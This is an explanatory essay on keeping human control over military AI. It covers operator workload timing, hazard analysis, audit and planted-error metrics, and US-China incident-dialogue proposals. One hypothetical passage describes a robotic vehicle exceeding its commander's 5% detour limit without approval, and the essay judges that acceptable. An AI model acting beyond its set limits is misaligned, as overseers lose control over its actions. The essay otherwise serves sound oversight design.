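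Designers often try to make an AI easier to understand by adding a dashboard that shows part of its reasoning. Puscas considers these efforts important but warns that they add complexity, which can compromise human control. One reason is that a dashboard takes time to read. If a reviewer has 36 seconds for each target and spends 20 on the dashboard, only 16 remain for the drone video and other evidence. The dashboard is worth having if it saves more than 20 seconds elsewhere or directs the reviewer to errors they would have missed.

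The operator also has to interpret the dashboard. A common technique colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software. If the colour covers a truck's roof, the operator must understand both launchers and the software to judge whether the roof is a good reason to call the truck a launcher. An operator without that knowledge may find the colours reassuring anyway, and experiments suggest that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust.

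### Advice from practitioners and design workshops

AutoPractices, a project led from the University of Southern Denmark, tried to develop guidance with people who know these systems. Its researchers surveyed and interviewed soldiers, lawyers, engineers and others, and held two workshops. By July 2025, 47 experts had taken part. In *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, Nadibaidze (2025) set out their suggestions as a step towards a practical toolkit, which the project planned to finish in December 2025.

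The project aims to protect human agency, which it defines as a person's ability to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. The crew that shot down the Tornado could act, since it could fire or hold fire, but its screen did not show that it lacked the codes for one form of identification. Lavender's reviewers could reject a name, but 20 seconds left them almost no time to deliberate.

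The experts did not limit their answers to weapons, so the guidance also applies to advisory software. Several of their suggestions concern the interface:

- It should make clear which tasks belong to the person and which to the AI, and developers should test it before the system enters service.
- It should let users know when the system is not working as planned.
- Users should be able to report problems to developers after the system enters service.

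Maven's developers already had something like the last of these when soldiers told them that bad weather was making an algorithm less accurate.

The experts also advised against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". This is a good standard for target lists that analysts prepare over days, but it is less realistic for missile defence, where there may only be time for a veto. The suggestions come from experience and opinion, and the project did not test whether following them reduces errors.

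Civilian researchers have started to study the motivation of the people who do this work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each:

20 × 60 seconds / 82 answers ≈ 15 seconds per answer

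Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases. When they designed their own interfaces on paper, they wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with colleagues and the AI.

Grading differs greatly from war, and the workshops explored what people wanted without measuring which interface caught the most errors. Still, the participants' wish to contribute something meaningful recalls the Israeli officer who felt he added only a stamp of approval. People who think a check is pointless are unlikely to do it well. Looking only for typical mistakes could also be dangerous when the serious error is unusual.

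### Command through limits set in advance

Hepworth and colleagues think operator control is the wrong aim. They define control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. An enemy can jam the radio link that such control requires, and waiting for the operator gives up much of the machine's speed. They also see a paradox in building an autonomous system and then restricting it so that a person can control it.

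An alternative proposal, "meaningful human command," would have commanders give machines the same kind of order they give subordinates under mission command. In that practice, which goes back to the Prussian army, the commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

In a fictional example, a robotic vehicle has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes it offers and tells it to make contact if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without an answer, and the commander approves once the message arrives.

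Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. In this case it was probably the right decision. On a one-hour journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is just over four, so the vehicle exceeded its limit by little more than a minute to help save a life.

The vehicle gained freedom to act when it lost contact with its commander, just when the plan no longer fit the situation. A weapon that behaved the same way would be much more dangerous. By contrast, the American directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits to end it or get further input from an operator. If the weapon cannot reach the operator, it has to stop.

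A weapon that obeys every limit can still attack the wrong targets if the facts those limits were based on change. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack trucks on a certain road for six hours, because only the enemy's army uses it. Two hours later, families start fleeing along the road in trucks. The weapon could attack them without breaking any of its limits.

The risk grows with time. If there is a 2% chance in any ten minutes of a change that would make the commander withdraw permission, the chance of at least one such change over n periods of ten minutes is

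1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance is 2% over ten minutes, but about 52% over six hours, or 36 such periods. The 2% is an illustration, and the real figure would be far lower on the open sea than in a town. Limits set in advance are therefore most useful when they cover a short time and the surroundings are simple.

Puscas gives this as a reason to keep the operator's interface, which lets a person intervene when events "invalidate planning assumptions". Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar point in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University. They argue that when a machine acts within preset limits, people have less influence at the moment it matters most. They propose compulsory human checks when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and auditable records of each decision. They do not show that operators would have time for these checks.

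The argument for relying on command is strongest where supervision is impossible, such as when an enemy has jammed the link or a missile is seconds away. It is a weaker objection to the Geneva texts, because they already accept limits set in advance as part of human control.

Command also depends on an interface, though a different one. The commander in the story compared routes by travel time and risk of detection, and the vehicle repeated the order back. For a weapon, the display should also list the assumptions behind the order, such as "no civilian traffic on this road", and warn the commander when one stops being true. Those warnings cannot get through a jammed link, so the commander would have to decide before launch how long the weapon may continue without contact.

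## Methods for finding situations in which people cannot keep up

The American directive and the Geneva texts leave each armed force to work out whether its crews can keep up with their software. A force can estimate this before a system enters service by timing the crew's work and tracing how errors could arise. It can later check the estimate against records of real use.

### Timing the crew's work

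Timeline analysis compares the time a crew needs with the time it has. On the scale in Hanover College's *Measuring or Predicting Workload*, 100% means that the operator is using all the available time. Analysts could go through these steps:

1. List everything the operator must do between the software's output and the end of the decision window, including answering the radio.
2. Time each task with ordinary crews in a simulator.
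3. Put the tasks on a timeline, noting which ones have to wait for others.
4. Compare the time needed with the time available, minute by minute.

The comparison between the time operators need and the time they have must be detailed, because averages can hide periods when operators cannot keep up. An operator with 30 minutes of work in an hour has a load of 50%, but if 15 minutes of that work arrives within ten minutes, the load for that period is 150%. Similarly, if a check takes 40 seconds on average but 90 seconds in one case out of ten, a 60-second window is longer than the average check but too short for about one check in ten.

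Workload analysis also covers how demanding the tasks are and whether one person can do several at once. An operator can listen to the radio while watching a map, but cannot read the map and a chat message at once. The US military standard *MIL-STD-46855A* requires an analysis of tasks and workload, including the probability and severity of human error and the potential for recovering from it. An error in a rushed check is less serious if the operator can still call the missile back. The standard also directs designers to minimise decisions made under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress.

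Timeline analysis assumes that operators will do the listed tasks in a sensible order, but some Tomahawk operators answered chat messages while a missile urgently needed a new target. The analysis would also have shown enough time for the altitude check on USS Vincennes, which needed only a few seconds, yet nobody made it. Hanover College notes that different measures of workload do not always agree well, which is another reason to watch how crews perform in a simulator before trusting the calculation.

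### Tracing how an error could happen

Hazard analysis starts with an accident the designers want to prevent and works backwards to its possible causes. One widely used method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), it covers errors in human decisions and organisational problems as well as broken components.

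The method has four steps. Applied to the Patriot order to "bring your launchers to ready", they might look like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a friendly aircraft. The hazard is a launcher that can fire at a target the software has misidentified.
2. **Map who controls what, and what feedback they get.** The tactical director gives orders to the crew, the crew changes the launchers' status, and in automatic mode the computer fires.
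3. **Find the circumstances in which each command is dangerous.** A command can be missing, given when it should not be, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. "Ready" is dangerous when the battery is in automatic mode.
4. **Explain why a sensible person might give it anyway.** The director may believe that the battery is in semi-automatic mode.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that, for human operators, analysts look for missing, late or unclear feedback and for wrong beliefs about how the system behaves. They then turn these findings into testable requirements. For Patriot, one might be that the display shows the firing mode beside the "ready" command. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that commands with the wrong timing or duration may be particularly hard to prevent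 when AI works much faster than the people controlling it.

This flaw is much easier to find after an accident has revealed it. STPA depends on analysts thinking of the right scenario, and it does not estimate how often that scenario will occur. Soldiers had seen false missile tracks before the 2003 invasion, so analysts could have learned about them from crews, but crews could not have told them about a trick that no enemy had yet tried.

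A NATO research group has drafted requirements for human control. One example, given by Boardman and McNeish in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, is that a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Each project replaces bracketed words like these with measurable values, then tests those values with users.

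This is far more useful than a general demand for human judgement, but it matters how the project chooses the value. If engineers write "20 seconds" because the weapon allows 20 seconds, the system will pass even if a proper check takes a minute.

### The weapon, its surroundings and its user

A crew may have enough time to keep up with a weapon in one place but not in another. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, lists the factors that account for this. It drew on a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional uses of weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

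| What to examine | Factors | A difficult combination |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Type of target, effects, mobility, sensors, complexity, time operating alone | A complex weapon that searches a wide area for people for several hours |
| Its surroundings | How far the user can predict, observe and control them, and whether an enemy can interfere | A town where the enemy is jamming the radio link |
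| Its user | Physical and mental abilities, understanding of the system, division of work | One tired operator who has not trained on the latest software |

Boulanin and colleagues also describe three kinds of control. A military can limit the weapon itself, such as by restricting its targets and how long it operates. It can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. Or it can have someone supervise the weapon through an interface. If one kind is weak, the others have to be stricter. They give the example of a ship under attack from many missiles, where people cannot select targets quickly enough, so the crew has to rely more on limiting the weapon and controlling its surroundings.

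This makes the factors useful for deciding what to do when a timeline analysis shows that the crew is too slow. But they have no weights or thresholds, so two teams could examine the same weapon and reach different conclusions.

The report focuses on autonomous weapons, but one of its warnings also applies to systems that wait for approval. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if a person rubber-stamps the machine's choice of target, the system may in effect be an autonomous weapon. Analysts should therefore not exempt a system from screening just because it has a human in the loop.

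The report also cites a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Murphy and Burke's rule would require 21 people for ten drones with one payload each, whereas the fan-out formula might allow one person to run all ten. The rule keeps someone free to watch for danger, but it requires the same number of people whether a drone flies itself or needs constant steering. For a new system, it would provide a cautious first estimate that timed trials could then correct.

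### Screening a base's defence against a drone swarm

Suppose 30 drones are flying towards an army base at 40 metres a second. The radar detects them 6 kilometres away, so they will arrive in 150 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to classify them, and the base must launch its interceptors at least 40 seconds before the drones arrive. The decision window is

150 − 10 − 40 = 100 seconds

The base has two operators. In simulator tests, an operator needs 20 seconds to look at one drone through a camera and compare it with the list of friendly flights. Checking 30 drones would take 600 seconds of work, but the operators have 200 seconds between them. Their load would be 300%, and they could check only ten of the drones.

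Six operators could barely finish their checks, and only if nobody called them on the radio. The base would need ten operators, each checking three drones, to keep every operator below the 70% limit that the Tomahawk experiments supported.

The base could instead ask one operator to judge the swarm as a group. This operator would confirm that the drones came from enemy territory and that no friendly aircraft was among them, a check that takes 30 seconds in tests. The other operator could use the window to look at up to five drones that stood out, such as one flying much higher than the rest.

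A group approval is sound only if the same facts hold for every drone, so the base has to make that likely. It could close the airspace to civilian aircraft and bring its own drones home along a separate route. A hazard analysis might then show that a friendly drone with a lost radio link would fly straight back, possibly into the middle of the swarm.

The display should therefore warn the operator about any friendly drone that is out of contact. The commander might accept the risk of shooting down an uncrewed drone by mistake, but not a helicopter. The software should never fire at anything that could be a helicopter unless an operator has checked it individually.

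| Arrangement | Time each operator needs | Decision window | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators check every drone | 300 seconds | 100 seconds | Fail |
| Six operators check every drone | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | Fail, because there is no slack |
| One operator judges the group in closed airspace | 30 seconds | 100 seconds | Pass |
| One operator judges the group, but the drones fly at 80 metres a second | 30 seconds | 25 seconds | Fail |

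The base can defend itself with group approvals as long as the airspace is closed and the drones fly no faster than 75 metres a second. At that speed the window is exactly 30 seconds. A base beside a busy civilian airport might be unable to close the airspace, and its defence would then fail with two operators.

Detecting the drones earlier would give the operators much more time. If the radar could detect them 12 kilometres away, the drones would take 300 seconds to arrive. The software and the interceptors would still need 50 seconds, so the operators' window would grow from 100 seconds to 250. Four operators could then check every drone individually and have time to spare.

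The calculation covers only the attack the analysts imagined. A real enemy might send a second wave while the operators are still dealing with the first, or have its drones follow friendly drones back to base. Analysts should write down the speed, number and behaviour they assumed for the attacking drones, so that people at the base can tell when the result no longer applies.

### Table-top exercises

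An operator may have time for a group approval that commanders or lawyers would never accept. A table-top exercise brings such people together to discuss a scenario without using real equipment. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes six such exercises that the UN's disarmament research institute held between September 2020 and June 2021, with a total of 198 experts from 75 countries.

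The experts considered four land scenarios in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were inside it, whether its location was known, and how much danger there was to civilians. Each attack had five steps:

1. find the target;
2. identify and track it;
3. make the final checks, including legal ones;
4. engage it;
5. assess the result.

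For each step, the experts chose between direct human control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop and no human supervision. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful, and legal experts what was lawful.

The experts did not reach a consensus, but few wanted either direct control or no supervision throughout an attack. They were generally most willing to give machines autonomy in finding and tracking targets. They wanted more human involvement in the final checks when civilians were at greater risk. In those cases, legal experts tended to favour direct control, while technical and military experts would also consider a machine that waited for approval.

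Engaging the target usually called for the strictest control, except when the target was in a known location with little or no risk to civilians. In that case, opinions were split almost equally among all four options. Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that a system that carried out every step without human control would not be feasible, desirable or lawful.

The scores were used to start discussions, not as statistics. They help show where engineers, officers and lawyers disagree, but an expert's choice of "human on the loop" on paper does not show that the human would have time to use the veto. In accepting approvals and vetoes, the experts also assumed that the operator could always communicate with the weapon.

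The exercises excluded decision-support software. After a pilot, the organisers also left out the earlier stages of targeting, in which people vet targets and estimate civilian harm, to allow more time for the attack. This was reasonable for talks about autonomous weapons, but a similar exercise would be unlikely to uncover the problem in Minab, where the database had contained the wrong information about the school for years.

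Organisers could make the method more useful by setting a time limit. In the drone swarm scenario, they could give participants a realistic screen and 100 seconds, and hide a friendly aircraft among the drones. Some experts in the UN exercises also wanted information about the enemy's capabilities, which the scenarios did not include. A participant playing the enemy could supply this information and change tactics halfway through.

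### Deciding what to examine first

A large military has far more AI systems than it could examine this closely at once. Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes three ways to rank the risks. Her essay, written for a US-Chinese dialogue, is about crises between states that begin when military AI fails or when a government uses it dangerously. A government could rank types of AI system by:

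- the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects;
- the number of foreseeable scenarios in which the system could cause a crisis;
- technical maturity, meaning how soon the system will be ready for military use.

The choice of method can change the order completely, as these invented figures show:

| System | Probability × deaths | Foreseeable scenarios | Ready for use |
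|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lists targets | 20% × 100 = 20 | 40 | Now |
| Automatic base defence | 10% × 10 = 1 | 60 | In one year |
| Nuclear early-warning software | 0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100 | 5 | In ten years |

Probability times seriousness puts the nuclear software first, counting scenarios puts base defence first, and maturity puts the target lists first.

Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, that analysts cannot foresee every scenario, and that predictions about maturity need regular updates. She sees no reason to trust one method more than another.

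Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, replied in the same publication that the probabilities cannot be calculated because there is too little data on how military AI fails in the real world. If the true probability for the nuclear software in the table were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, its score would fall from 100 to 10, behind the target lists. Governments have no existing data that would let them determine which figure is right.

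Sun also thinks that simulated scenarios will always be incomplete. He thinks maturity may be the most practical measure, but warns that a seemingly immature technology may suddenly come into use. He suggests prioritizing systems that are nearly ready while continuing to monitor emerging ones.

Much of this agrees with the limits Sisson had already acknowledged. Sun goes further by proposing a detailed log of errors, including cases where an AI's decision differs greatly from what people expected. Such a log could eventually supply some of the missing data on probability. He also argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because the person often just gives formal approval.

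Sisson replied that her model was meant to help people from both countries discuss the underlying choices, not to prove or predict anything. That is a fair defence of a model for diplomats, but a military trying to find overloaded crews needs something more specific, because none of the three rankings reflects whether a person has time to intervene.

A military could start with the systems whose errors would do the most harm, and compare the time an operator needs for a check with the time available. It can measure both times in a simulator.

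### Signs that a crew is falling behind

Once a system is in service, its records can show whether the screening was right. Each of the most useful figures can also mislead:

| Figure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per approval | Much shorter than a proper check took in tests | Some cases really are easy |
| Rejection rate | Much lower than the software's error rate | Reviewers may be rejecting the wrong items |
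| Backlog | Growing from hour to hour | Reviewers can clear it by checking less |
| Errors found afterwards | Rising, or mostly of one kind | Auditors may rely on the same wrong information |

The size of the backlog and the time spent on each review are more informative together. Suppose four reviewers who could just keep up with 40 nominations an hour now receive 80. If the backlog does not grow, they must be spending an average of no more than three minutes on each nomination instead of six. A commander who looked only at the backlog would think the team was coping well.

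A rejection rate far below the software's error rate, as with Lavender, suggests that reviewers are missing errors, but a high rejection rate does not prove that supervision is good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

Asking the crew how well they are coping is not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed them.

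Crews may also learn to satisfy whatever their commanders measure. A reviewer who must spend at least two minutes on each approval can open the file and wait, and one whose superiors expect a 5% rejection rate can reject every twentieth name. Commanders can reduce the temptation by using the figures to adjust staffing and the flow of targets rather than to rate individuals.

A better measure is whether the reviewer looked at the evidence that could have exposed an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on checking AI-written briefs. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. The briefs were much simpler than a target file, and a reviewer can open a document without reading it, but this measure is harder to fake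 than a minimum review time.

Auditors should check approvals as well as rejections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the machine, to find out whether they were rubber-stamping. It also suggests requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree, but a crew defending against missiles does not have time to do that.

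Even a perfect audit result leaves some doubt. A rough rule is that if auditors examine n independent cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. For 300 approved targets, that is

3 / 300 = 1%

With an error rate of 1%, a campaign like the one in Iran, with 13,000 targets, could still include up to 130 mistakes. Auditors would also need independent evidence about each target, because checking the military's own database would have wrongly confirmed that the school in Minab was a naval facility.

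### Planting errors in exercises

Audits reveal errors only after a crew has missed them. In an exercise, organisers can plant known errors among the software's recommendations and count how many the crew catches.

Suppose they plant 50 errors and the crew catches 20. The catch rate is

20 / 50 = 40%

Another 50 errors might give a different figure by chance. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a 95% range of about 28% to 54%. If the software makes 50 real errors in 1,000 recommendations and the crew's catch rate is in that range, the crew will miss between 23 and 36 of them.

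That range is narrow enough to show that the crew is missing many errors, but too wide to show that a new display has raised the catch rate from 40% to 50%. If the crew caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

Organisers also need to count the correct recommendations that the crew rejects, because a crew could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. They should report different kinds of error separately. If the crew caught 18 of 25 obvious errors but only 2 of 25 subtle ones, reporting only the overall catch rate of 40% would hide that it missed 92% of the subtle ones.

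Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as *Counting the Bandages* warns. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio, for use in software security, that could measure the difference. It divides the share of the machine's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses. If reviewers miss 60% of planted errors but later audits show that they missed 90% of the software's own, the ratio is

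90% / 60% = 1.5

A ratio above 1 means the exercise made the reviewers look better than they are. One possible reason is that they see the software's answer before forming their own view, and so share its mistakes.

The error rate also matters. If one recommendation in ten is a planted error, the crew will be more alert than in real work where one in a hundred is wrong. But at one in a hundred, a test with 50 errors needs 5,000 recommendations. If each takes six minutes to review, the test takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for four people. Most armies would probably use fewer errors and accept a less certain result, or spread the test over many training days.

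Testers should be very careful about planting errors during a real campaign. If a reviewer missed a false target, someone would have to remove it before it reached a pilot.

Organisers can plant only the mistakes they think of, and an enemy will look for others, so a separate team could play the enemy and invent deceptions that neither the crew nor the organisers know about in advance. Boardman and McNeish recommend debriefs throughout a system's life, particularly soon after it enters service, when developers retrain its model, and when it moves to a new environment. At the base, a single attack by drones flying faster than 75 metres a second would justify repeating the screening.

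## Proposals for regular exchange of experience on interface design

An army can fail to pass on what it learns about its screens even to its own units. In 2003, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but nobody told the American units in Kuwait. Armies of different countries share such lessons even less.

Several officials and researchers want states to exchange experience of military AI regularly. Most write about incidents, testing or human control, and mention interfaces only in passing. Diplomats would call such an exchange a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step states take to reduce misperception and accidental conflict. It might also prevent some accidents, because a crew that hears about another country's mistake can check its own equipment for the same flaw.

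### Allies and other willing states

Sharing experience is easiest to justify among allies because many of them use the same equipment. More than a dozen countries operate Patriot, so a command that confuses an American crew may also appear on a German or Japanese crew's screen.

Scientists from NATO countries can form joint research groups through the Human Factors and Medicine Panel of NATO's research organisation. These groups typically last about three years, which is too long to wait when a fault is urgent, such as a launcher firing when its crew does not expect it to, so crews also need a way to warn each other within days. NATO's draft requirements for human control let countries share a method without sharing secrets, because every country can use the same test and keep its own figure for "[sufficient time]" private.

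A larger group of states has endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) counts 54 supporting countries besides the United States. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to resist automation bias. The declaration also provides for further discussion among its supporters, but sets no schedule for them to tell one another what went wrong.

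The international summits on responsible military AI have come a little closer to proposing regular exchanges on interface design. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed principles that encouraged them to share information about how they oversee military AI. The United States and China did not sign.

The UN General Assembly also arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Their scope is broader than that of the Geneva weapons talks, so they can cover advisory software such as Maven. Rival states can attend too, but the format suits general statements better than technical detail. If 100 delegations split three six-hour days equally, each would have about 11 minutes, which is hardly enough time to explain a problem with one display.

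### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

The longest-running talks on AI and security between the United States and China are unofficial. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Because the participants do not represent their governments, the governments have "total deniability" and can adopt an idea or ignore it, David Edelman, an American participant, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

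Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, set out a list of possible measures in the publication that contains Sisson's risk rankings. Three of them could cover interfaces:

- a shared classification of failures and incidents;
- an exchange of principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapon systems, including documents on the process "(not code)";
- advance notice of exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, followed by readouts on safety lessons and best practices.

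The classification would need a category for misunderstandings between people and machines. The Vincennes shootdown would be hard to place in Sisson's categories of technical failures and government uses, because Aegis had the correct altitude and nobody intended to attack an airliner. Officials could file it under "accidental destruction", but engineers would learn nothing from that label about where to display altitude.

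Kahl's readouts are the closest of the three to a regular exchange of experience, because armed forces hold exercises every year. After an exercise like OFFSET, a country could report in its readout that the commander coped well with a large swarm but struggled when position data arrived late. Another country could use that lesson without knowing how the robots navigate.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed the error log described earlier. Engineers would record the type and effect of each error they can explain, such as a disconnected sensor or faulty data, and list unexplained decisions in regular assessment reports.

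Sun also wants the two countries to converge on standards for "human-machine interaction protocols". None of the other proposals comes as close to naming interface design. A log of surprising decisions by software would have missed the Vincennes case, in which the software behaved as expected, so the log should also record cases where the operator misread a correct display.

In the 2026 collection, Sun is more cautious and advises the two governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". The main shared principle is their 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible if each military starts its own log now and the governments decide later what to share.

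Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection, proposes a channel for clarifying anomalies during an incident. The aim would be to establish whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and to leave the question of blame until later. Qi suggests a minimal template. Filled in for an invented incident, in which a Chinese uncrewed patrol boat turns towards an American destroyer, it might read:

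- **Time window:** 14:05 to 14:20.
- **Affected sector:** one uncrewed patrol boat.
- **Confidence in attribution:** low.
- **Signs of spoofing:** the boat's reported position jumped two kilometres.
- **Containment:** the operator has stopped the engines and recalled the other boats.

If the message arrived in time, the destroyer's captain would learn that the turn was probably not an attack. The existing defence telephone link is far too slow for this, because callers must give 48 hours' notice, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Qi's template also leaves out what the boat's operator could see, which would matter for preventing the next incident. The two sides could add that afterwards, once the urgency has passed.

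In *Preventing Blind Trust*, Jeong and Yeo suggest that each country train its own commanders and operators to recognise automation bias. The cases, lessons and dilemmas from those courses could then become an agenda for unofficial or semi-official talks. The idea is attractive because each military would benefit from the training even if the talks never happened.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that combines several of these elements. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical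 or strategic value in them.

### The official dialogue since May 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The previous attempt was a single meeting in May 2024. In the Brookings discussion, Ryan Hass, a former American official, calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides came with different expectations of the agenda.

The new dialogue began in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to hold another exchange in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication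 as soon as possible.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

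Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It is unclear whether the November exchange on AI took place.

This dialogue is an awkward place to discuss interfaces, although Bessent's phrase about human judgement could cover them. It grew out of trade talks, and Bessent was describing tests of advanced models, not warship displays. An exchange on interfaces would need naval officers, air-defence crews and the engineers who design their consoles, so the planned military memorandum or the maritime talks would suit it better.

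CNAS similarly argues that revived military talks should cover AI. Its example is an autonomous drone ship from one country colliding with a ship from the other. Both navies would want to know quickly whether the collision was deliberate, and later why nobody stopped it.

### Yearly reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, staged mock attacks and sometimes collided. In 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain who saw guns turning towards his ship could not be sure this was only harassment.

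The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It prohibits simulating attacks on the other side's ships and dazzling people on the bridge with searchlights. It also requires crews to use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. After an incident, each navy sends information to the other through its naval attaché. Delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

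These yearly meetings gave the agreement much of its value. Naval officers brought evidence of particular encounters and discussed what the ships should have done. They could treat a complaint that might have become a diplomatic protest as a question about seamanship, and put it to someone who had also commanded a ship.

The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting but did not end the reviews.

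Several features probably helped:

- The subject was narrow, and neither navy had to reveal how its weapons worked.
- Both navies wanted to avoid collisions, whatever else they disagreed about.
- Officers handled most of the work with little publicity, so neither side gained much by posturing.
- The next meeting was already on the calendar, so nobody had to make a political concession to ask for one.

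Dangerous incidents became less common after 1972, though better relations in the 1970s may also have contributed. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to challenge their right to be there.

An interface exchange would lack an advantage of the naval reviews, in which crews on both sides had witnessed the same event. If a Chinese drone boat turns towards an American destroyer, the destroyer's radar records the turn, but only the Chinese navy knows what its operator saw on the screen, so the Americans would have to rely on the Chinese account.

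The US-Chinese maritime talks could still add a standard question to each review about what the operators saw and what they thought it meant. The answers would be useful even if some were incomplete. For example, if an operator reported that the boat's position had frozen on the display, both navies could check whether their own displays clearly mark old positions.

A yearly schedule does not guarantee yearly meetings, however. China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The Soviet reviews continued through worse crises, perhaps because both governments cared more about the reviews' safety benefits than about showing displeasure by cancelling them.

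### Confidential reporting in aviation

The naval reviews dealt with incidents that the other side had noticed. With many interface problems, an operator catches the mistake in time and nobody else hears of it. Civil aviation has a well-tested way to collect reports of such near misses.

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance and chart allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

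The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began running the programme on the FAA's behalf. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name and contact details.
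2. An analyst reads it and may call the reporter to ask what happened.
3. NASA removes the name and other identifying details and returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter.
4. The analysts send urgent warnings to people who can fix the problem, and add the anonymous report to a public database.

The FAA will also generally not fine people or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

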